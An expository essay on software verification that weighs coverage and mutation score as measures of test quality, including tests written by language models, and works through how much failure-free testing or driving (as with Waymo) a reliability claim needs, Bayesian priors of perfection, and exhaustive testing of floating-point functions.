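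They also calculated the share of mutants killed among only those in code the suite had run, which measures how thoroughly the suite tests that code. Suppose mutants are spread evenly through a program. A suite that covers 50% of the code and kills 80% of the mutants there kills 40% overall, while one that covers 60% and kills 70% kills 42%. The second suite kills more mutants overall but tests the code it runs less thoroughly. When suite size was held fixed, this measure generally had a low correlation with coverage.

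Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage should not be a quality target. They found that statement, branch and modified condition coverage (a close relative of MC/DC) ranked the suites almost identically, and suggested that the aviation requirement for MC/DC may raise costs without necessarily raising quality. Their data support this suggestion only weakly, because even the full suites reached only 9% to 70% modified condition coverage, while the aviation requirement is complete coverage. They acknowledge that some earlier studies found a benefit only at very high coverage, which their suites rarely reached.

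At the same conference, Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014) reported an apparently opposite result in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*. They compared about 250 Java projects from GitHub, using each project's own full suite. Statement coverage predicted mutation score with an R² of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect prediction, and τ was 0.82. They forced the fitted line through zero, which usually makes R² look higher, but τ doesn't depend on the line. For tool-generated suites, R² was 0.72 and τ was 0.54.

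The two results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The GitHub projects ranged from barely tested to thoroughly tested, and a project whose tests run 10% of its code will almost certainly kill fewer mutants than one whose tests run 90%. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared equally large samples of one project's tests, where coverage varied less. The GitHub data give some support to this explanation, since τ fell to 0.46 among the 41 projects with at least 80% statement coverage. A manager can reasonably worry about a project with 20% coverage, but has much less reason to prefer one with 91% to one with 88%.

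Both studies measured effectiveness with mutants, which may make coverage look more useful than it is. Groce and colleagues explain that tools place mutants throughout a program, usually at least one per statement, so a suite that skips a statement misses the mutants in it. Real faults may be concentrated in a few difficult places, so coverage could be a poor predictor of whether a suite detects them even if it predicts well how many mutants the suite kills.

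### Mutants and real faults

Just and colleagues directly tested the link between mutants and real faults. They isolated 357 faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants. From the developers' tests they built 480 pairs of suites. The second suite in each pair had one new or strengthened test that exposed the fault. It had a higher mutation score than the first in 75% of pairs, but higher statement coverage in only 46%. Among the 258 pairs where coverage did not rise, mutation score still rose in 59%.

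For 95 of the 357 faults, the tests that revealed the fault killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that stronger or new kinds of mutation could have represented 32 of these, but found no suitable kind for the other 63. The missing escape call was among the 32, since a tool could imitate it by deleting such calls. But the study made its mutants from the repaired programs, where the call was present, and a tester with the faulty program would have had no call to delete.

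Groce and colleagues make the more general objection that the study mainly shows that suites detecting more faults also kill more mutants. A developer needs evidence of the reverse, that killing more mutants will lead to detecting more faults.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, challenged the earlier result, arguing that it had not controlled for suite size. They used real faults from four C programs and five Java programs, combined developers' tests with generated ones, and sampled thousands of random suites. Mutation score correlated moderately to strongly with fault detection when suite size varied, but only weakly when size was fixed. They also found that fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so most of the mutants counted in a mutation score are unrelated to the fault in question.

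Yet when they compared the suites with the highest mutation scores to random suites of the same size, the high-scoring suites detected significantly more faults. They concluded that mutants are good guides for improving tests even though the correlation is weak. This is possible if the benefit appears mostly at high scores, because a correlation over the whole range would then understate it.

### The argument over suite size

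Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) tried to settle the dispute in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*. Three of them, Gopinath, Holmes and Just, had published conflicting results six years earlier. They argue that suite size is not a confounder (an outside factor that produces a misleading correlation) and that researchers should not artificially hold it constant.

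Part of the argument against holding suite size constant is that developers write tests to exercise a feature, reproduce a bug or reach untested code, and the number of tests results from those goals. If a developer adds ten tests to cover ten new branches, the suite grows because the developer wanted more coverage, so controlling for size removes some of the effect under study. The number of tests is also a poor measure of effort, since a programmer can combine many tests into one or split one into many.

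The other part is statistical. A suite either detects a particular fault or does not, and the correlation between a yes-or-no result and a continuous score cannot reach 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution and a share p of suites detect the fault, the maximum is

r_max = φ(z) / √(p(1 − p)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and z is the point on it with a share p of the area to its right. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the suites detect the fault, and 0.58 when 10% or 90% do.

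Closure-100, a fault in the Closure compiler, shows how low the maximum correlation between mutation score and fault detection can be. Of the 6,068 tests in the pool, 23 reveal the fault. A random suite containing 10% of the pool has about a 90% chance of leaving out any one of these, so it misses all 23 with a probability of roughly 0.9^23, or 9%. The other 91% of suites detect the fault whether their mutation scores are high or low. The correlation therefore cannot exceed 0.56, so even a perfect relationship would count as moderate under conventional guidelines.

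Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation between mutation score and detection for four faults, first with every suite at 10% of the pool and then with sizes varying from 0% to 20%:

| Fault | Share of tests that reveal it | Correlation, size fixed | Correlation, size varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart-24 | 42% | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Math-6 | 2.0% | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Closure-100 | 0.38% | 0.31 | 0.70 |
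| Lang-51 | 0.01% | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The correlations for Chart-24 and Math-6 are zero because almost every suite of that size detects the fault, leaving nothing to predict. For Lang-51, which only one test reveals, fixing the size raises the correlation. If size were only a confounder, fixing it should have lowered all four correlations.

This is a strong reply to Papadakis and colleagues, who correlated scores with the detection of individual faults. It is a weaker reply to Inozemtseva and Holmes, who measured effectiveness as the share of mutants detected, not as a yes-or-no result. Against their study, Chen and colleagues have to argue mainly that random suites of a fixed size do not resemble the suites people write.

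They also ran an experiment closer to practice. For each of 231 real faults, they built suites from the developers' tests in two ways. One method added a test only if it covered something new, and the other only if it killed a new mutant. Both methods beat random suites with the same number of tests, so size could not explain the advantage. Coverage did at least as well as mutation until the suite covered everything the developers' tests could cover. After that, switching to tests that killed new mutants worked best.

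Teams that delete tests to save time can weaken a suite even if its coverage stays the same. In the same experiment, when Chen and colleagues cut suites down to the tests needed to preserve coverage, the suites lost much of their ability to detect the faults. Most suites that they cut down while preserving mutation score kept that ability.

### Tests written by language models

Language models can now write tests in large numbers, and researchers commonly judge these tests by coverage. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, examined whether the earlier findings apply to them. They used 11 models and ran two of them both with and without extended reasoning, which made 13 configurations. For each of 318 Java methods that had once contained a real bug, each configuration wrote one suite from the repaired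 code and another from the faulty code, for a total of 101,123 tests. A suite detected the bug if at least one of its tests passed on the repaired version and failed on the faulty one.

When the models wrote tests from repaired code, those with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs, with a Pearson correlation of 0.86 (1 is a perfect straight-line relationship). Mutation score correlated equally strongly with bug detection. The correlations were weaker for statement coverage (0.62) and modified condition coverage (0.57), so the choice of coverage measure mattered more than it had for Inozemtseva and Holmes. Limiting every suite to ten tests left the correlation for branch coverage at 0.86. Zhao and colleagues suggest that suite size matters less here because a model writes each suite for one method, so the number of tests partly reflects how much the method does.

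The figure of 0.86 rests on only 13 points, some of which are the same model in two modes. A conventional 95% confidence interval, which treats the points as independent, runs from about 0.59 to 0.96. Most of the models date from 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

To measure the correlation within a single model, the researchers repeatedly drew 100 methods at random, with the test suites the model had written for them, and compared the suites' average coverage with the share of bugs they detected. The correlation was usually below 0.2. Coverage can therefore help a team choose between models, but it is a weak guide to which of the chosen model's suites will catch a bug.

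When the models worked from faulty code, coverage and bug detection were only weakly correlated in every comparison, including the one across models. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the reason with a method that should report whether two pieces of text have the same contents. Java can store text in several types of object, including String and StringBuilder. The correct method compares the characters, so "abc" in a String equals "abc" in a StringBuilder. The faulty method uses Java's built-in comparison for Strings, which returns false whenever the other object is not a String.

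Given the correct code, a model wrote a test that expected the two to be equal, but given the faulty code, it wrote a test with the same inputs that expected them to be unequal. Both tests run the faulty comparison, so they contribute the same coverage of the faulty program, but only the first detects the bug. The second passes because the model took the expected answer (the test oracle) from the code the test was supposed to check. If a developer later fixed the method, the second test would fail and make the fix look like a mistake.

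More tests of the second kind would raise coverage without making the bug any easier to find. Mutation testing doesn't help either, because it starts from tests that all pass on the program, so a tester would have to discard the one test that fails because of the bug before calculating the score.

The result for correct code is still useful for regression testing, where a team assumes the current version works and wants to catch faults that later changes introduce. To find existing faults, the model needs another source of correct answers. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which documentation helped models infer what faulty code was meant to do.

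Coverage can also stop distinguishing between models once all of them score highly. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python* (Al-Ahmad, Harshvardhan and colleagues, 2026), ten configurations of newer models wrote tests for 100 Python classes. Among the suites that ran successfully, line and branch coverage were close to the maximum for every configuration, while mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2%. Suites written by people had a mutation score of 88.3%, but on a different subset of the classes, so the figures do not show that the models' tests were better. The study also did not measure whether suites with higher mutation scores find more real bugs.

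### Using a coverage figure

A coverage figure does support one firm conclusion, which is that the tests provide no direct evidence about how the code they never ran behaves. Inozemtseva and Holmes, despite their doubts about coverage as a target, recommend it for finding the under-tested parts of a program. The useful part of a report of 85% statement coverage is therefore the list of statements in the other 15%. (For neural networks, where almost any input runs all the code, researchers have proposed counting activated neurons instead.)

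Someone then has to find out why the tests missed each item on the list. If the code handles a rare error, such as a full disk, the team probably needs a test that causes the error. If no input can reach the code, or no requirement calls for it, removing it may be better. Any new test's expected result should come from the requirement, because a test that merely runs the code will take it off the list without checking what it does.

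## Working out how much failure-free testing a reliability claim needs

To estimate how often a program will fail, engineers have to run it on inputs like those it will receive in use and count the failures, because code coverage does not give a failure rate. For critical software they hope to count none, and a short formula then gives the failure rate that a failure-free run can support.

### Deriving the formula

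Suppose a program fails at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour, and nothing that happens in one hour affects its chance of failing in the next. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is then e^(−λT). A program that fails once every 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of passing a 1,000-hour test, so passing is weak evidence that a program fails less often than that. The same program has only a 1% chance of passing a 4,600-hour test.

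A tester who wants to claim that the rate is below r therefore picks a small probability, a, and tests for long enough that a program with a rate of r would survive with only that probability. Setting e^(−rT) equal to a gives

T = −ln(a) / r,

and the tester's confidence in the claim is 1 − a. For a rate below 10^-3 per hour at 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is 4.6, so the test takes about 4,600 hours, or 192 days. For a rate below 10^-9 per hour at 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is 3.0, so the test takes about 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years.

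The target of 10^-9 per hour comes from aviation, where regulators want no catastrophic failure in the operating life of an aircraft type. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) derives the number from that requirement. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10^7 hours. If the design has 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can have a rate of only about 10^-9 per hour.

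A confidence of 99% means that a program with a failure rate of r would have failed during 99% of such tests. It does not generally mean that the rate has a 99% probability of being below r, though it does if the tester started out regarding every possible rate as equally likely. On that assumption, a program that has run for T hours without a failure has only a 50% chance of running for another T hours without one.

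For software that acts only when called on, such as an emergency shutdown system, testers count failure-free demands instead of hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates both counts for the safety integrity levels of IEC 61508. Level 4 means fewer than 10^-8 dangerous failures per hour, and the paper requires 300 million failure-free hours to show this with 95% confidence. The standard's own table, reproduced in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), requires 3 billion hours, enough to show a rate of 10^-9. A supplier who claims "enough hours for level 4" could mean either figure.

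### One failure in a billion hours

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system that may fail with a probability of 10^-9 during a 10-hour mission. This is 10^-10 per hour, so the average time to a failure is 10^10 hours. Running several copies at once shortens the wait for the first one:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
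|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies. A failure-free demonstration at 95% confidence would take three times as long as the table shows.

Reliability growth models let testers estimate the latest version's failure rate without a fresh test, but finding enough faults to reach a very low rate can still take too long. Testers repair each fault they find, record how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate from a curve fitted to those rates. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. At ten inputs per second, the 10-hour requirement becomes 2.8 × 10^-15 per input, which the fitted curve predicts after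 23 repairs. Finding the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years, because it would cause a failure only about once in 10^14 inputs. Across the six programs in the experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

The shortcut saves so little because each repair to this program cuts the failure rate only about fourfold, so the last bug the testers need to find is nearly as rare as the failures the requirement allows. The calculation also assumes the curve holds at failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data.

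Hardware engineers reach very low failure rates by running several units in parallel. Some software engineers hoped to do the same by having separate teams write programs from one specification and using a voter to select the majority output. Suppose each of three programs has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two fail on the same run is about 3 × 10^-12, or about 10^-8 per hour at one run per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the figure could be anything from zero to about 10^-2 per hour.

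In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions fail independently, using 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Separate teams can make mistakes on the same difficult cases, and any mistake in the specification affects them all. Diversity may still help. Daniels and Tudor cite a 1997 analysis of the same data by Les Hatton, who estimated that a vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times more reliable than a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the factor would have been nearly 500 at the experiment's average failure rate of 0.0007 per input.

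Even if better programs did fail independently, no feasible experiment could show it. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails at a rate of 10^-5 per hour, and joint failures occur at 10^-7 per hour. A 100-year test would probably show no joint failures. A tester who took this as proof of independence would calculate a joint failure rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

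Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly on a test bench. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, the expected testing time to the first failure falls from 1.14 million years for a system with ten inputs per second to 32 years for one input per hour, and 16 days for one input per month. They doubt that this helps much, since slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and someone has to work out whether each answer is right. The exception doesn't cover flight controls, which receive ten or more inputs per second, but it may cover a reactor's shutdown system, which also has a less extreme reliability target. Rushby considers failure probabilities down to about 10^-4 measurable by random testing, and reports that assessors have used such testing on a nuclear protection system.

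Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini asked in 1993 what other evidence could contribute. In passages that Daniels and Tudor quote, they argue that even if the best design practices produced an ultra-reliable system, nobody would know it was ultra-reliable until it had been used a great deal, and that better statistics would not change this. Regulators of airliner software therefore rely mainly on evidence of how the developers worked, which Littlewood and Strigini thought fell far short of the assurance needed. Good practice may well make failures much rarer, but nobody has measured by how much.

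Daniels and Tudor reply that the situation has improved. After nearly 30 years of DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, and with about 27,000 commercial jets in service, no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because software developed under these standards failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but the evidence came from operating the aircraft, as Littlewood and Strigini said it would have to. It also reflects verification more than validation. In the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the software met its requirements, but those requirements made it push the nose down when a sensor failed.

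### Assumptions behind the hours

The formula assumes that future use resembles the test. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the operational profile must be identical, not just similar, and give the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode. A certain combination of inputs triggers this mode, and the software stops doing its normal job. The operating record shows no failures because that combination never came up, but a new customer's equipment occasionally produces it.

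Requiring future demands to have a profile identical to the record's seems slightly too strict. The share of unfamiliar inputs only has to be small compared with the claimed failure rate. Suppose a record supports a failure probability below 10^-4 per demand, and one future demand in 1,000 is of a kind missing from the record. At worst, the program fails on all of those, and the failure probability rises to about 1.1 × 10^-3, or 11 times the claim. For a claim of 10^-9, the allowable share is so small that the profile has to be almost identical.

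Part of the operational profile may be unknown. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

The failure rate must also stay constant. Daniels and Tudor imagine a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it has run for 35,040 hours without failing by the end of 28 February 2020, and it fails the next day. At 95% confidence, those hours support the claim that the rate is below one failure in 11,700 hours. The claim is true, because the program fails about once in 35,000 hours, but the average doesn't show that the failure comes on a predictable date and hits every copy at once. Running many copies for a short time has a similar limitation, since a million copies that each run for an hour cannot reveal a fault that appears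 in the second hour.

The formula also assumes that testers detect every failure. If the test oracle catches only half of them, the true failure rate could be twice what the formula gives, and if it catches a tenth, the rate could be ten times as high as the formula gives. A failure in one part of a system can also hide a failure in another.

Finally, the software must not change. One failure doesn't invalidate the test if nobody repairs the program, but it raises the amount of testing needed for 95% confidence from 3.0/r to 4.7/r. A repair or an update creates a different program, so Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any change unless the developer can justify keeping the old data.

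Failure-free hours on an old version may still be some evidence that the new one is reliable. Suppose a tester is 99% sure that a program's failure rate is below 10^-3 per hour, and then a programmer changes it. If the tester thinks there is a 5% chance that the change introduced a fault that causes failures at that rate, their confidence drops to about 94%. More hours on the old version could never raise it above 95%, because they contain no information about the new code. If a version without the fault almost never fails, the tester needs about 1,800 failure-free hours on the new version to get back to 99%. A team that releases every week would have to run 11 copies day and night to fit those hours between releases.

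### How far a driverless car must drive

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3.0 divided by the 2013 rate) without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

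A real fleet will have some fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances needed to measure a rate or to show an improvement:

| What the miles must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
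| Rate 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection is right about much safer cars. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's normal approximation gives 177 million miles, which is impossible, because even a car that never kills anyone needs 275 million. The objection does not affect the 275 million figure, which they derived from the binomial distribution, and it matters little at 11 billion miles, where they would expect about 99 deaths.

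### Which claims Waymo's miles support

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the Google project that became Waymo had driven about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, now a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, announced on 24 September 2026 that it had passed 270 million miles. Waymo's safety data give 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its percentages imply roughly these counts:

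| Crashes involving | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or a death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to support the claim that they have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in these areas. Even the last row, with only three crashes, is strong evidence. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to 8.8, which is still 85% below the human figure, if that figure is right.

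An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. Driverless car companies must report even trivial contacts, so the researchers had to judge which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22% of the 736 incidents. The results varied by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin,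 where the sample was small, it was 4% higher.

The claim that Waymo's cars kill fewer people is harder to support. The comparison counts deaths and serious injuries together, so none, some or all of its three crashes could have been fatal. If none were, the upper limit on the fatality rate after 271.3 million miles is 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark of 1.09. If one was, the limit is 1.75, and if all three were, it is 2.86. The fleet was driving about 50 million miles a quarter, so it probably passed 275 million within about a week.

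Passing that mark would not answer the question, because 1.09 is the wrong benchmark for Waymo. It is based on people killed on all American roads, including those on freeways and motorcycles, while Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes and compares them with human driving on surface streets. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, so the choice of unit also changes the rate. A fair comparison needs the rate at which vehicles are involved in fatal crashes on the streets where Waymo drives. The large drop in serious crashes still suggests fewer deaths, provided that serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal with Waymo than with human drivers.

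The results also apply only to the conditions in the data. Waymo says its cities have no appreciable snowfall, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars use only urban roads the company has already mapped. The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some critics think the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The safety researcher Phil Koopman warns in the same article that aggregate figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases. Neither criticism refutes the claim that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars has reduced injuries, but a buyer choosing between Waymo and a sober driver in a new car needs a comparison with that kind of driver and car.

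Waymo approves each software release separately, so the total also combines miles from different versions. This matters more for rarer events. If one version drove 50 million miles in a quarter without a serious crash, those miles alone would support a rate below 0.06 per million, well under the human benchmark of 0.21. The same miles without a death would support only a rate below 6 per 100 million, more than five times the national figure. Waymo can therefore check each new version for serious injuries within months, but for deaths it has to rely on miles driven by earlier versions. Waymo argues that its cars are "safe enough" in a separate safety case before release, and doesn't treat the crash data as proof.

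### Adding prior evidence

The main objection to requiring such long tests is that engineers know more about a program than its failure-free hours. They know how simple it is and how carefully people checked it, and they may have a proof that part of it is correct. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior, a probability assigned before testing, and update it with the test results.

One useful prior is the probability that the program is perfect, meaning that it will never fail. A perfect program must meet its requirements, and the requirements must also be right. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, show why this probability helps with long lifetimes. A fleet of 400 airliners might make 3.6 million flights in 30 years. If a critical program fails on one flight in 10 million, the chance that the fleet never experiences a failure is 70%. If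 the program has a 90% chance of being perfect, the chance of no failures is at least 90%, however many flights there are.

Rushby, building on an idea of Littlewood's, splits the probability of failure on a demand into two factors:

P(failure) = P(imperfect) × P(failure if imperfect).

Suppose an assessor believes a shutdown program has a 10% chance of being imperfect. The most cautious assumption is that an imperfect program always fails, which gives a 10% probability of failure on a given demand. If the assessor instead assumes that an imperfect program fails on one demand in 1,000, that probability is 0.1 × 0.001, or 10^-4.

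Now the program passes 4,600 test demands without a failure. An imperfect program with the assumed failure probability of one in 1,000 would have had only a 1% chance of doing so, so the probability of imperfection falls from 10% to about 0.1%, and the product falls to about 10^-6. But this result depends on that assumption. Conservative Bayesian methods avoid it by using the failure probability that gives the worst result, which here is about one in 4,400. A program with this failure probability fails less often, but it has a 35% chance of passing the whole test, so passing is weaker evidence against it. In this worst case, the probability of failure on the next demand is 8.5 × 10^-6, or one in 117,000.

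The same calculation with other priors gives very different answers:

| Belief in perfection before the test | Worst-case failure probability after 4,600 clean demands |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 16,500 |
| 90% | 1 in 117,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1.2 million |

An assessor who raises their prior belief that the system is perfect from 90% to 99% improves the result tenfold without running another test. If they have no such belief, the worst case has no useful limit. The strength of the claim therefore comes mostly from the prior, and a regulator should examine that prior at least as closely as the test log.

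Bertolino and Strigini think a prior above 90% can be plausible for a program of a few lines that compares a sensor reading with a limit, or for a claim that covers only one kind of failure and rests on a formal proof. They would justify the number by looking at how many similar programs from the same company turned out to be free of defects. In most cases there are too few similar programs, and nobody collects the statistics.

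To show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of a company's programs are perfect, an assessor needs a sample of 29 similar programs that are all perfect. To show that at least 99% are perfect, also at 95% confidence, the assessor needs 299. The assessor must also establish that each program in the sample is perfect, and the fact that it has not failed yet doesn't show that.

A careful development process can't replace these statistics. The first software delivered for the Space Shuttle had a bug that would cause a synchronisation error in more than one start-up in 100. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission. Bertolino and Strigini use both cases to argue for realistic testing even when developers expect the software to be perfect, since a single realistic test would have exposed the Ariane defect.

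The probability of perfection is perhaps most useful in systems with two channels. Aircraft often have a complex program that does the work and a much simpler monitor that watches for danger. Littlewood and Rushby proved that the system's failure probability is at most the complex program's failure probability multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities would repeat the mistake of assuming independence, because an imperfect monitor may fail on the same difficult inputs as the complex program. Their method avoids this because a perfect monitor does not fail on difficult inputs either. If the complex program fails on one demand in 10,000 and the monitor has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the system's failure probability is at most 10^-6.

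The assessor still has to supply both numbers, and one misunderstanding could make both wrong. Rushby suggests reserving some probability for this case. If the assessor allows one chance in 1,000 that a shared error defeats both channels, the total becomes about 10^-3, and nearly all of it comes from the shared error.

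## Deciding whether every case must be tested

Even after a very long test without failures, a program may still fail on an input it has not yet met. People who find this risk unacceptable sometimes demand exhaustive testing, which means running a system on every possible input in every relevant internal state. They argue that because each test covers only one case, a guarantee requires testing every case in its range.

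Testing every case is necessary only if running a case is the only way to learn about it. Suppose a program controls a heater by using 80 degrees if the requested temperature is above 80, and the requested temperature otherwise. The result can never exceed 80, because it is either 80 or a request that is at most 80. This reasoning covers all 18 billion billion values of a 64-bit request without anyone running the program.

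Dijkstra used the term "enumerative reasoning" for following the program text and treating each branch separately. He used mathematical induction for loops. If a property holds before the first pass and every pass preserves it, it holds after any number of passes. He admitted that the length of his proof for one two-line loop infuriated him, and he didn't expect programmers to write such a proof for every loop.

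Reasoning of this kind assumes that the compiler translates the program correctly and that nothing else changes the heater's setting. Testing also relies on assumptions, because a run shows what happened once, on one machine, and the tester infers that the program will do the same next time. Deterministic assurance requires accounting for every case, but testing is only one way to do that.

### How long enumeration takes

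Inputs with b bits in total have 2^b possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work:

| Inputs | Cases | At a million tests a second | At a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit number | 65,536 | 0.07 seconds | 0.00007 seconds |
| One 32-bit number | 4.3 billion | 72 minutes | 4.3 seconds |
| Two 27-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^16 | 571 years | 208 days |
| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10^19 | 585,000 years | 585 years |
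| Two 64-bit numbers | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^22 years |

The third row is Dijkstra's multiplier, which he said would take more than 10,000 years to test exhaustively. A thousand machines, each running a billion tests a second, would now finish in five hours. But a thousandfold increase in speed makes room for only ten more bits of input in the same time, and today's processors multiply 64-bit numbers, which have far too many possible pairs to test.

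In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argued that exhaustive testing had become feasible for some useful embedded software. His test environment ran 320 cases per second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in service. He suggested that, at this rate, a 32-core machine could test every input to a program with three 8-bit integers and three one-bit flags within 24 hours. Those inputs have 27 bits, or 134 million cases, which would take only 3.6 hours. Two more flags would still fit within 24 hours, but a fourth 8-bit integer would stretch the run to 39 days.

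Most of the testing time was spent running the test oracle, a formal specification that computed the right answer. Without the oracle, the software ran about a million cases per second per core, about 3,000 times as fast as with it. Anyone planning an exhaustive test therefore needs to know how fast the answers can be checked, as well as how fast the software produces them.

### Functions that testers have run on every input

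Mathematical functions such as the sine and the logarithm are good candidates for exhaustive testing, because many take a single number, and a single-precision number occupies 32 bits, which allows at most 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Their exact results usually have endless digits, so the computer has to round. Testers measure the error in units in the last place (ulps), where one ulp is the gap between neighbouring numbers that the format can represent. When the computer rounds to the nearest number, a correctly rounded result is the best possible and is at most half an ulp from the exact value.

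Mikaitis, Giordano and Rizyal (2025), in *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Julia*, ran 24 functions of the Julia programming language on every 16-bit and 32-bit input in their domains. The worst 32-bit errors ranged from just under 0.5 ulps for the square root to 2.41 ulps for the hyperbolic sine and cosine. Because they tested every input, these are the true maximum errors for the version and machine they used. For 64-bit inputs, they ran each function for an hour on 168 cores, which covered at most two in every 100 million possible values. The largest error they found was 2.46 ulps, but untested values may produce larger errors.

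Testing every input can find a fault that a sample would almost certainly miss. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision for glibc 2.31* (Zimmermann, 2020) reports that the function for powers of ten in a release of the GNU C library rounded incorrectly on exactly one input. A random sample of a million inputs would have had about one chance in 4,300 of including it.

These runs don't require a supercomputer. According to a comment in the test code of Oil Shell, a command-line shell, a single-threaded test of all 32-bit floating-point numbers takes 12 minutes. Functions with two arguments are much harder to test exhaustively. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision*, Gladman, Innocente and colleagues (2025) tested the one-argument functions of 13 libraries on every single-precision input. For the power function, which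 has about 2^61 usable pairs of positive inputs, they could only search for bad cases and report the worst they found.

Testers can also easily misjudge which set a test has exhausted. A test in the source code of Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, checks a routine that converts text into numbers. The test writes each 32-bit floating-point number as text, uses the routine to convert it back, and compares the result with the original number, which is the right answer. But the routine's input is text, and people can write the same number in endless ways, such as 0.5, 0.50 and 5e-1. The test therefore covers every 32-bit number in only one of its possible spellings.

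### Where a complete run falls short

A keypad lock with a four-digit code has 10,000 possible inputs. Suppose it should also lock out anyone who enters three wrong codes. A tester who enters all 10,000 in a row tests only the first three before the lockout, unless one of them is right. The lock's response depends on both the code and the number of earlier mistakes (none, one, two, or enough to trigger the lockout), so there are 40,000 cases to test.

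In floating-point arithmetic, the rounding mode is stored state of this kind. It controls whether the processor rounds to the nearest number, up, down or towards zero. Gladman and colleagues found that AMD's single-precision hyperbolic tangent was correctly rounded on every input when the processor rounded to nearest. But with rounding towards zero, the function returns 1 for an input near 9.01, when it should return the largest single-precision number below 1.

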